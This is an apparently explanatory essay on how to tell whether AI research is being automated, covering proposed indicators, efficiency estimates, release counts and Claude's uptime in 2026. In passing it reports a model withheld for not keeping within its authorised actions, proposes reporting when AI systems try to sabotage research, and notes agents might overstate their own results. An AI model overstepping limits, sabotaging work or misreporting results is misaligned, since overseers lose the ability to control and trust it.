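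The number of model releases is a poor sign of whether AI research is being automated, because automation could lead to more releases, fewer, or more releases of weaker models. The researchers mentioned two main reasons for secrecy. A company that sells its best research tool helps its rivals, and chips that serve customers can't run experiments. But companies also need revenue and must impress investors, which gives them reason to release models. A laboratory might also release a stream of smaller models while it keeps the best one.

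Toner and colleagues propose watching the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells. The gap should widen if the internal model is a valuable researcher. But a gap of several months isn't enough to show automation, because OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4, long before anyone thought AI could do most of the company's research. The gap would have to grow beyond what safety testing and the cost of serving the model could explain.

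**Steadier service under heavy load** would be one sign of automated engineering. Agents can read large amounts of unfamiliar code and fix faults that people never had time for. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's developer service by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

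However, the same agents also write new code, some of it faulty, faster than people can review it all. A service may also fail because it has too few chips to meet demand, which better code can only partly fix. Even a service that almost never failed would mainly show that AI was good at maintaining software, and would be little evidence of who was choosing and interpreting the experiments.

**A falling human share of research work** is the most direct of these signs of automation, but it depends on what is counted. Humans' share of the code written, hours worked or tasks completed may differ from their share of the ideas that made a model better. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Toner and colleagues suggest counting the improvements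 for which an AI system would deserve first authorship, which is harder but closer to what people want to know.

The share of work still done by people is also a bad guide to the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster than people did, and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. If each step has to wait for the one before, the whole process runs only about nine times as fast. If AI then takes over the last 10% at the same speed, the process runs a hundred times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Chan and colleagues warn that their measures could show extensive automation while progress hardly changed, and then move only slightly when the last bottleneck was removed and progress sped up sharply.

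Researchers' jobs may also change. If they keep finding new tasks that AI can't do, they could remain essential even when a survey based on their 2024 tasks shows almost complete automation.

### Who could measure it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, some of which concern whether people can still oversee the research. The table lists the seven most directly related to automation.

| Measure | Expected change under automation | Another possible cause | Who can observe it |
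|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Falls sharply for a long time | Better data, larger training runs | Companies; outsiders can make estimates |
| Staff reports of time saved | Rise | Enthusiasm for new tools | Companies |
| How researchers spend their time | Less programming, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities | Companies, with tracking software |
| Number of researchers | Eventually falls | Funding, the job market | Companies; outsiders partly, from LinkedIn |
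| Compute for the company's own AI agents | Grows relative to compute for customers | Weak customer demand | Companies; outsiders roughly, from spending |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips | Companies |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Become more numerous and important | Rules that differ from actual practice | Companies |

Most of these signs need careful interpretation. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute. If chip prices rise by 30%, as rental prices did in 2026, and nothing else changes, compute's share rises to 66% even though AI has taken over no work. Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction, by growing while AI takes over work. A researcher who directs many agents is worth more than before, so a company may hire more people until automation is nearly complete.

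Some signs are more useful in combination. If the compute for a company's own agents grows faster than the compute for its customers, growth in the business alone can't explain the difference. Chan and colleagues also suggest trials that compare people working alone, AI systems working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI systems alone regularly beat the mixed teams, people no longer add anything, at least on those tasks. Such trials are expensive, and the results would depend on the tasks chosen and the participants' skill.

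CSET's list includes many similar indicators, partly because some of the same people were involved. Helen Toner, for example, took part in a workshop that informed Chan and colleagues' work. Toner and colleagues sort their indicators by how early they would give warning. Benchmarks can give early warning because a model must be able to do a task before a laboratory can delegate it. Data on spending, hiring and the tasks staff delegate show what laboratories are doing, but may arrive late.

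Toner and colleagues arrange research skills as a ladder, from engineering at the bottom through running experiments and having ideas to strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, so useful evidence about those skills might appear only shortly before full automation. Until then, how quickly models improve at the lower-rung skills gives a partial clue. The workshop's organisers marked three indicators as both valuable and especially feasible to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as compute multipliers, and researchers' own impressions.

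Neither list includes how often companies release models or how reliable their services are. Outsiders can see these signs most easily, but for the reasons above they are among the least informative. The best evidence is inside the companies, which might exaggerate automation to attract investors or play it down for fear of government intervention. In 2024, many of them stopped publishing how much compute they used for pre-training.

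Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry totals made public. They think this would suit information about how companies use compute, what share of research spending goes to compute, how much AI takes part in major decisions, and when AI systems try to sabotage the research. Non-profit groups could estimate companies' headcount and compute use from public sources. When CSET published its account in January 2026, the new transparency rules in California and the European Union barely covered these indicators. Outside inspectors can fill part of the gap if a company lets them in, as Anthropic did with METR.

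### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have also written automation into their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Chan and colleagues quote it, has a threshold based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", a twofold speed-up. Because the threshold is about automation, AI has to be the cause of the speed-up.

The industry's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled in 2024, but the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which human researchers developed. If the threshold didn't require AI to be the cause, a company could come close to it through an ordinary good idea.

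Working out AI's contribution requires an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have progressed without it. Suppose progress is 2.4 times as fast as before, and extra staff and chips alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast. AI then accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold of 2. If extra staff and chips alone would have made progress only 1.2 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 2 and the laboratory has reached the threshold. Nobody can observe the 1.5 or the 1.2 directly, so judging whether a laboratory has reached the threshold may depend on the laboratory's own estimate.

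OpenAI's policy measures the help that researchers receive, whereas Anthropic's threshold measures the progress that results. OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement covers models whose impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This standard is easier to judge, because managers know roughly what such an engineer can do. But a laboratory could meet it without speeding up at all if its new assistants spent most of their time waiting for chips.

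## How fast is efficiency improving, and what would a sudden gain look like?

A series of large compute multipliers would be better evidence of automated research than frequent releases or a steadier service. But whether a gain counts as large depends on the normal pace of improvement, and researchers disagree about that pace. Their estimates of how much the training compute needed for a fixed result falls each year range from about threefold to about sixtyfold. A laboratory that became five times as efficient in six months would be improving much faster than the lowest estimate but more slowly than the highest.

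### Three ways to estimate the pace

The cleanest way to measure efficiency gains would be to train models of several sizes with a 2023 training recipe and a 2026 one, then compare the compute each recipe needs to reach the same result. Few people outside the AI labs can afford to do this at the scale of the leading models. Most researchers instead estimate the gains from existing models, using release dates, estimates of training compute and some measure of ability.

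In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated how fast efficiency is improving from about 230 language models released from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods make every parameter and every token count for more each year. For example, if parameters counted for 1.6 times as much and tokens for 1.7 times as much, efficiency would grow by 1.6 × 1.7, or about 2.7-fold. Their preferred fit gave about that rate, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 8.4 months. People usually round it to threefold a year. This widely used estimate covers only pre-training and is imprecise. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

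Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a general capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is the model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models of different sizes made with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

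The weak point is k, which is estimated from 12 models. If k is small, extra compute helps little, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. Estimating k from the original LLaMA family alone would give a rate of about 5-fold a year, LLaMA 2 about 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 about 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method and gets much higher numbers. Its author, a member of MIRI's technical governance team, picked a series of levels on a widely used index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to estimate the rate of improvement. Across the twelve levels that gave a rate, the median was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted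 by his judgment of which levels were most trustworthy was close to 60-fold. The individual rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which is a reason to prefer the median. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap arises because MIRI measured how quickly developers can cheaply reproduce an ability that some model already has. Forecasts of automated research depend more on how quickly better methods improve the best models, which probably happens more slowly.

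Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model to imitate the leading one, a technique called distillation, or use the leading model to write training text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold. But imitation doesn't save a comparable amount of compute when a laboratory is training a model better than any it can copy.

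Newer models may also take less compute to train but more to use. To check his result, MIRI's author compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model generated so many more tokens that it cost more to run. Part of the measured saving in training compute therefore came from using more compute at inference.

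Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the level of performance a researcher picks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* gives an example from image recognition. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better methods appear to contribute little. At a hard level, better methods appear to account for nearly all the progress, because the old ones might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach it.

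Comparing models from different companies adds noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly reflects differences in how OpenAI and xAI train models. Treating it as a trend would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244-million-fold a year. The 2024 estimate has a related flaw, since it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author led that 2024 work, cites a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

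A commenter on MIRI's full analysis, posted on LessWrong as *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that large, inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had made later models look impressive. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks themselves, which would exaggerate progress. Even so, he forecast a reduction of about 13-fold for the next year.

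Nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training efficiency is improving, because developers publish too little about the compute it takes. An Epoch AI author guesses that efficiency across all stages of training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. That seems a reasonable reading of poor evidence, and the width of the interval is more useful than the central estimate.

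### A few big changes or many small ones?

Automated researchers would probably be good at trying thousands of small changes, so it matters whether past gains came from such changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

The team trained small models and swapped out one improvement at a time, such as the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the parameters, or the way the network represents word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design because the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for changes the team could not test, the total gain was under 100-fold.

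The team traced most of the rest to gains that grow with compute, mainly the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, the older network design it was compared with in the previous section. Removing the smaller improvements made since 2017 barely changed how the transformer scaled.

The team then extended the scaling curves it had measured to the compute of notable models in 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor |
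|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352× |
| Dividing compute between model size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7× |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, laboratories made one major discovery in 2017, and its benefit grew each time they bought more compute. A plot of efficiency by year would have shown steady progress even in years when nobody found anything important.

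Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on the baseline. A sparse transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 63% a year as training runs get larger, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of about 2, so the yearly growth is zero.

The large-scale figures are extrapolations. The biggest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure assumes the curves continue to training runs many thousands of times larger. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and it leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

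Better data may explain much of what is missing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, compared with 3.7-fold for better recipes. Here too the gains overlapped. Multiplying them gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe and newest text together improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year.

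Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations. They think careful filtering may help big models less, since a big model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Even so, the experiment suggests that adding up a laboratory's separate compute multipliers will overstate the total.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has provided another check with nanochat, a small open project for training a chatbot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, compares its training cost with GPT-2's. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The essay attributes about sixfold to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100-fold for everything else, or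 1.9-fold a year.

The essay also questions Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because more chips are harder to connect, the share of their computing power it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but it has only avoided losing part of the compute it bought. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain would count the same progress twice. The essay's author admits having no experience training language models, and Amodei may be thinking of unpublished gains. But an automated laboratory could easily make the same mistake when its agents report their own results.

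### What falling prices can show

Outsiders rarely know how much compute a company used, but they can see what it charges. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. But price per token is a poor guide to efficiency when newer models write many more tokens to answer the same question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. The pace varied greatly with difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

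A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a more efficient model. Suppose a company spends $4 on computing to serve a million tokens and charges $10. If it cuts its price to $5 to compete with a new rival, the price halves but the model needs as much computing as before. Cheaper chips also lower prices without improving the model, and a company may sell below cost to win customers.

To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. After also allowing for better chips, they attributed about a threefold fall in price a year to more efficient methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and puts hardware's contribution at about 1.3-fold. Methods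 and hardware together account for about a fourfold fall, so competition would explain the remaining factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.5.

The match with the threefold estimate for pre-training is partly a coincidence, because that estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model and the other figure concerns the compute needed to answer questions. The forum essay on nanochat suggests that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of answering questions. Each time the best models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and a cheap model passes a level that used to require an expensive one.

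*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline because it used something closer to an ordinary price index. It related the list prices of hundreds of models to their estimated capability, rather than following the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, so the same money bought 1.7 times as much each year. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, as new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini joined the market. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

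Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would matter more to a customer, but could not establish that it had fallen. Nor did he show that it had stayed the same. He had only one count of the tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months, so he could not test Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

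Prices are therefore a poor sign of automated research. They normally fall in steps, so a sudden drop isn't unusual. They can also stay flat while efficiency improves quickly, if demand exceeds what the available chips can supply. This year's rise of about 30% in chip rental prices may have had that effect. The newest abilities also keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on these benchmarks cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

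### Recognising a fivefold gain

Suppose a laboratory announces that it now needs only a fifth of the training compute it needed six months ago for the same performance. Efficiency gains multiply, so the right comparison uses logarithms:

pace relative to normal = ln(5) / (0.5 × ln(r))

Here r is the normal gain in a year, and 0.5 is the length of the period in years. At threefold a year, half a year normally brings a gain of √3, or 1.7. A fivefold gain is then 2.9 times the normal pace. The other estimates give very different verdicts:

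| Normal yearly gain | Basis | Normal gain in six months | Pace of a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.7× | 2.9 times normal |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4× | 1.8 times normal |
| 10× | Epoch AI, a guess | 3.2× | 1.4 times normal |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 4.0× | 1.2 times normal |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7.7× | 0.8 times normal |

The rate to use depends on the kind of gain. The lower rows apply if a cheap model matches a rival's six-month-old flagship, and a fivefold saving is then about what one should expect. The upper rows are more suitable if a laboratory has improved its own best recipe without copying a stronger model, and a fivefold saving would then be surprising.

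When efficiency improves at 2.9 times its normal pace, effective compute speeds up by less than that, because the laboratory is also adding compute. If its training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months. Effective compute would normally grow about 3.5-fold in that time, but with the faster efficiency gains it grows tenfold. On a log scale, that is 1.9 times the usual pace, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, even if AI caused all of the extra gain.

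Errors in estimating compute can also produce much of an apparent fivefold gain. If the true gain was an ordinary 1.7, but outsiders overestimated the old model's compute by a factor of 1.7 and underestimated the new model's by the same factor, they would calculate a gain of about 5. The laboratory knows how much compute it used, but it can still misjudge the gain if it tests at only one scale, because the gain may differ at another. A convincing report would compare the old and new recipes at several scales, using the same data for both when the claim is about algorithms.

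A single jump could also be an ordinary human discovery, so the next six months are more informative. In the previous section's invented example, one rare sign raised someone's confidence from 20% to 60%. If a fivefold gain is such a sign, a second, independent gain would raise confidence to 90%. The gains would not be independent if the second came from applying the first discovery to a larger model.

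To test how soon outsiders could notice a speed-up, Ho and colleagues (2025) simulated benchmark results for a world in which capabilities suddenly start improving twice as fast. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months if the speed-up affected all models and the data were moderately noisy. But when nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with one as without. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that progress had sped up would raise that to about 40% after an alarm, and the alarm wouldn't show whether AI was responsible.

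### What AI has contributed so far

AI systems have already made training more efficient. The best-known example from a leading model is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

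Amdahl's law also explains the difference between 23% and 1%. Code that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its running time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the code accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that.

Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, targeted a whole training run, though a tiny one. An AI agent edits nanochat's training code, runs a five-minute experiment, keeps the change if the model improves, and tries again. After about two days, Karpathy combined the useful changes, and nanochat reached GPT-2's level in 11% less training time. The agent had found the changes on a small model, and they also worked on one twice as deep. This is encouraging, but both models are tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory.

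Anthropic's number is far larger. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast on average, compared with about three times as fast for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

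If efficiency triples each year, AlphaEvolve's 1% equals about three days of normal progress and autoresearch's 11% about 39 days. The 52-fold gain measures Claude's skill at a programming task. Taken at face value, it would equal 3.6 years of progress, but Anthropic can't train its next flagship model with 1/52 of the compute.

One reason is that the test code leaves plenty of room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years on the code that trains leading models. According to the forum essay on nanochat, this kind of tuning might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, but a version that people had worked on for many months perhaps only three times as fast. The chips also limit the gain, because a training run that already uses 40% of their computing power can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better use of them.

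Faster code also doesn't improve what a model learns from each operation. To reduce the operations needed for a given ability, AI would have to find better data, a better network design or a better training method, and then show that the advantage holds in a large run. Even then, the benefit may come late. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as a laboratory has the training compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden improvement in algorithms would produce little until the laboratory got more chips.

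Data may be the more promising target. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that many past improvements in training text look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. It would filter the text in a new way, train a small model on the result, test it and repeat. Autoresearch runs a similar loop on nanochat's code. If Patel and Han are right that better text mattered more than better recipes, a sudden gain in efficiency could come from this routine work, without any brilliant new idea. But most of the text they tested was filtered from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much more filtering can help.

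## Do frequent releases or steadier service show anything?

Outsiders can rarely measure a laboratory's efficiency, but they can count its model releases and service outages, as people did in 2026. The releases seemed to support the idea that AI had begun to improve itself, while Anthropic's frequent outages seemed to count against it.

### Mollick's claim

The business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) wrote on X on 19 June that if AI can improve itself "even in a very limited way", laboratories should be releasing both models and products faster. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this but no other laboratory was, including those that had seemed to be catching up in 2025.

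Comparing laboratories is useful because better chips and published research should speed up every laboratory's releases. If only two laboratories speed up, the cause is probably something the others lack.

The next day, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting five laboratories' major releases since the start of 2023. SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek had not sped up steadily.

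The same figures allow another reading. This table compares the latest four quarters with the average of the ten quarters before them.

| | Releases a year, early 2023 to mid-2025 | Releases, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 6 | 2.1× |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 5 | 2.1× |
| Google | 1.6 | 4 | 2.5× |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 2 | 1.7× |
| Meta | 2.8 | 0 | – |

By this measure, Google sped up slightly more than the two laboratories Mollick named. SwiftAlerts discounted Google because its releases came in a burst in the spring of 2026, after a nearly flat 2025. That caution is fair, but the contrast between laboratories then depends on when two or three models came out. The figure of zero for Meta also looks wrong, because Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) that Meta released a successor to its Llama models in April.

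The numbers are also very small. Anthropic's tripling was from about two releases a year to six. If each of those eight releases had been equally likely to fall in either year, the later year would have had six or more of them about one time in seven. Laboratories don't choose release dates at random, but a pattern that chance could produce so easily is weak support for a theory about self-improvement.

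SwiftAlerts acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same pattern. Funding is a strong rival explanation because Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. Mollick's comparison rules out causes that all laboratories share, but not the advantage in money and chips that those two have.

SwiftAlerts still tentatively favours a feedback loop, which it calls "offline RSI". Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own agent, Codex, in a similar way. Each model stays fixed until the next version, but it helps the organisation produce that version a little faster.

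That mechanism is plausible, but the supporting evidence is weaker. SwiftAlerts cites FlashAttention-4, software that reached 71% of an Nvidia B200 chip's computing capacity in March 2026. Its developers share their work openly, so it can't explain why two laboratories would pull ahead. SwiftAlerts also mentions two famous researchers who had just moved to OpenAI and Anthropic. They arrived too late to affect the count, and if they do speed up future releases, that won't be evidence of automated research.

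### What counts as a release?

SwiftAlerts tried to leave out minor updates, so that a new version number alone wouldn't count as a release. But its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which someone else might have considered minor.

A looser definition of a release changes both the totals and the ranking. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, a live list, includes variants that differ in size, speed or purpose, such as GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal. Late in 2026, it listed 32 releases from OpenAI over 180 days, 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic. OpenAI's rate was about 65 a year, compared with five in SwiftAlerts' count, and Google moves ahead of Anthropic. The two counts cover different periods, but not different enough to explain a factor of 13. Across all developers, the tracker listed 37 releases in the latest 30 days, 30% fewer than in the previous 30, but this doesn't show that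 AI research slowed by 30%.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* covers a longer period, listing 223 releases from ten laboratories between June 2018 and July 2026. An AI tool apparently compiled the list at a user's request, so some entries may be wrong. The list shows 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, a fourfold rise in two years.

The timing of the releases weakens their apparent support for Mollick. The count grew 2.6-fold in 2024, before programming agents were in wide use, and 1.5-fold in 2025. Subtracting the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases from the total leaves 63, which include everything before 2023. Even if all 63 had come out in the first seven months of 2026, the yearly rate would be 108, only 1.3 times the 2025 count. On these figures, growth in releases was slowing while laboratories were handing more of their work to AI.

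Only 27 of the 223 models, about one in eight, took the outright lead on benchmarks. Counting changes of leader avoids crediting a laboratory for trivial variants, but it mostly measures how close the competition is. Suppose two laboratories improve equally fast and each releases a model every six months, with their releases staggered by three months. Every release takes the lead, so the lead changes hands four times a year. If one laboratory then falls a year behind, the lead stops changing hands, even though the best model is improving as fast as before.

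### Twice the releases, the same progress

Suppose two laboratories each start with a model that scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One releases a model every six months and gains 8 points each time, while the other releases one every three months and gains 4 each time.

| Month | Half-yearly releases | Quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 150 | 154 |
| 6 | 158 | 158 |
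| 9 | 158 | 162 |
| 12 | 166 | 166 |

Both laboratories gain 16 points in a year. The quarterly schedule does benefit the second laboratory's customers, because their model is on average 2 points better than the other laboratory's, which is about six weeks of progress at this pace. But a laboratory gets this benefit only once, when it changes its schedule.

The whole industry seems to have moved in this direction. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in capabilities to 2024, well before the burst of releases that SwiftAlerts found, and its index has risen at a fairly steady rate since. If laboratories had released more models and improved each one by as much as before, the index would have risen faster.

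Laboratories can now release smaller improvements more easily because they can pre-train one model, give it several rounds of reinforcement learning and release a version after each round. OpenAI may have done something like this. If thezvi's reading of its perplexity chart is right, pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. SwiftAlerts lists five OpenAI releases from that period: GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. They were real improvements, but they may not have needed five separate advances in pre-training, let alone five that AI discovered.

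Release counts also miss models that a company does not release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI remained the busiest laboratory on LM Market Cap's tracker, where its newest entry was GPT-6.1 Terra Pro, even though it had withheld the model that would have been the best evidence of its progress.

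Pauses in training affect the count later and less predictably. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, so any gap in its releases will appear well into 2027.

Correcting for all this would require multiplying the number of releases by the average improvement in each, which gives progress per year. The index already measures that directly. Release counts therefore add little information beyond the capability scores and are much easier to inflate.

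### Why would automation make a service steadier?

No one at a leading laboratory seems to have publicly named steadier service as a sign of automated research. The closest is an example in *When AI builds itself*, where Anthropic describes how employees get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new engineer might have to fix a broken button, while a more experienced one gets a goal such as "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." Anthropic uses the example to explain what is still hard for Claude, and does not predict that its service will become more reliable as Claude improves.

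The idea is still reasonable. Better engineering should reduce software faults, and more efficient models should let the same chips serve more people, making the service more reliable at busy times.

The effect of load can be surprisingly strong. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time:

average time = time to handle one request / (1 − utilisation)

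Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity in use. If handling a request takes 3 seconds, users will experience these average times:

| Utilisation | Delay factor | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 1.9 | 6 seconds |
| 80% | 5 | 15 seconds |
| 86.4% | 7.3 | 22 seconds |
| 95% | 20 | 1 minute |
| 99% | 100 | 5 minutes |

Delays grow so fast because requests come in bunches. A server that is idle half the time clears a bunch quickly, but one that is idle only 5% of the time may still have a queue when the next bunch arrives.

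If a laboratory running at 95% utilisation finds a way to serve twice as many people with the same chips, utilisation falls to 47.5% and the delay factor drops from 20 to 1.9. Users should therefore easily notice a large gain in serving efficiency, at least for a while.

Unfortunately, a small gain would be obvious too. If the same chips could serve 10% more people and demand stayed the same, utilisation would fall to 86.4%, which would remove nearly two-thirds of the delay. Buying 10% more chips would have the same effect. When a service suddenly feels much faster, the cause may be a breakthrough, a modest improvement or more chips.

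Demand can also use up the gain. Epoch AI estimated that demand for programming agents was roughly tripling each year relative to the capacity to serve them. At that rate, a service that had doubled its efficiency would be back at 95% utilisation in about eight months. A laboratory might also move the spare chips to research before customers needed them.

Real services spread requests over thousands of chips, so delays stay short until utilisation is closer to 100% and then rise even more steeply. If demand exceeds capacity, the queue would grow without end, so the company has to turn requests away. Anthropic's servers do this by returning error 529, which means "overloaded".

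A company can also limit use before outages occur. In *AI #162*, thezvi quotes Thariq, an Anthropic employee, who announced that the company was adjusting subscribers' five-hour session limits for Claude at peak times to manage growing demand. Weekly limits stayed the same. This is a sensible way to avoid outages, but it makes the service steadier by restricting use when demand is highest.

### Claude's record in 2026

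Availability, or uptime, is the share of time a service works. A service with 99% availability can be down for 7.2 hours in 30 days, and one with 99.9% for 43 minutes. Engineers call these levels "two nines" and "three nines".

The AI companies had trouble reaching two nines (99%) of uptime. In late April, anderegg.ca's *Uptime golf* (2026) put Claude at between one and two nines over three months and ChatGPT at about two. At this level, the count depends on the period measured. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* (2026), written after an outage the next day, notes that Claude Code had one nine over the past 60 days but two over the past 90.

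The June and August figures in the table below come from the status page where Anthropic (2026) reports faults to customers. The April figures come second-hand from Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026). Brackets show the equivalent downtime over 90 days.

| 90 days to | Chat website | Developer service | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 98.73% (27 hours) | 98.94% (23 hours) | 99.11% (19 hours) |
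| 10 June | 98.82% (25 hours) | 99.17% (18 hours) | 99.02% (21 hours) |
| 26 August | 99.36% (14 hours) | 99.46% (12 hours) | 99.38% (13 hours) |

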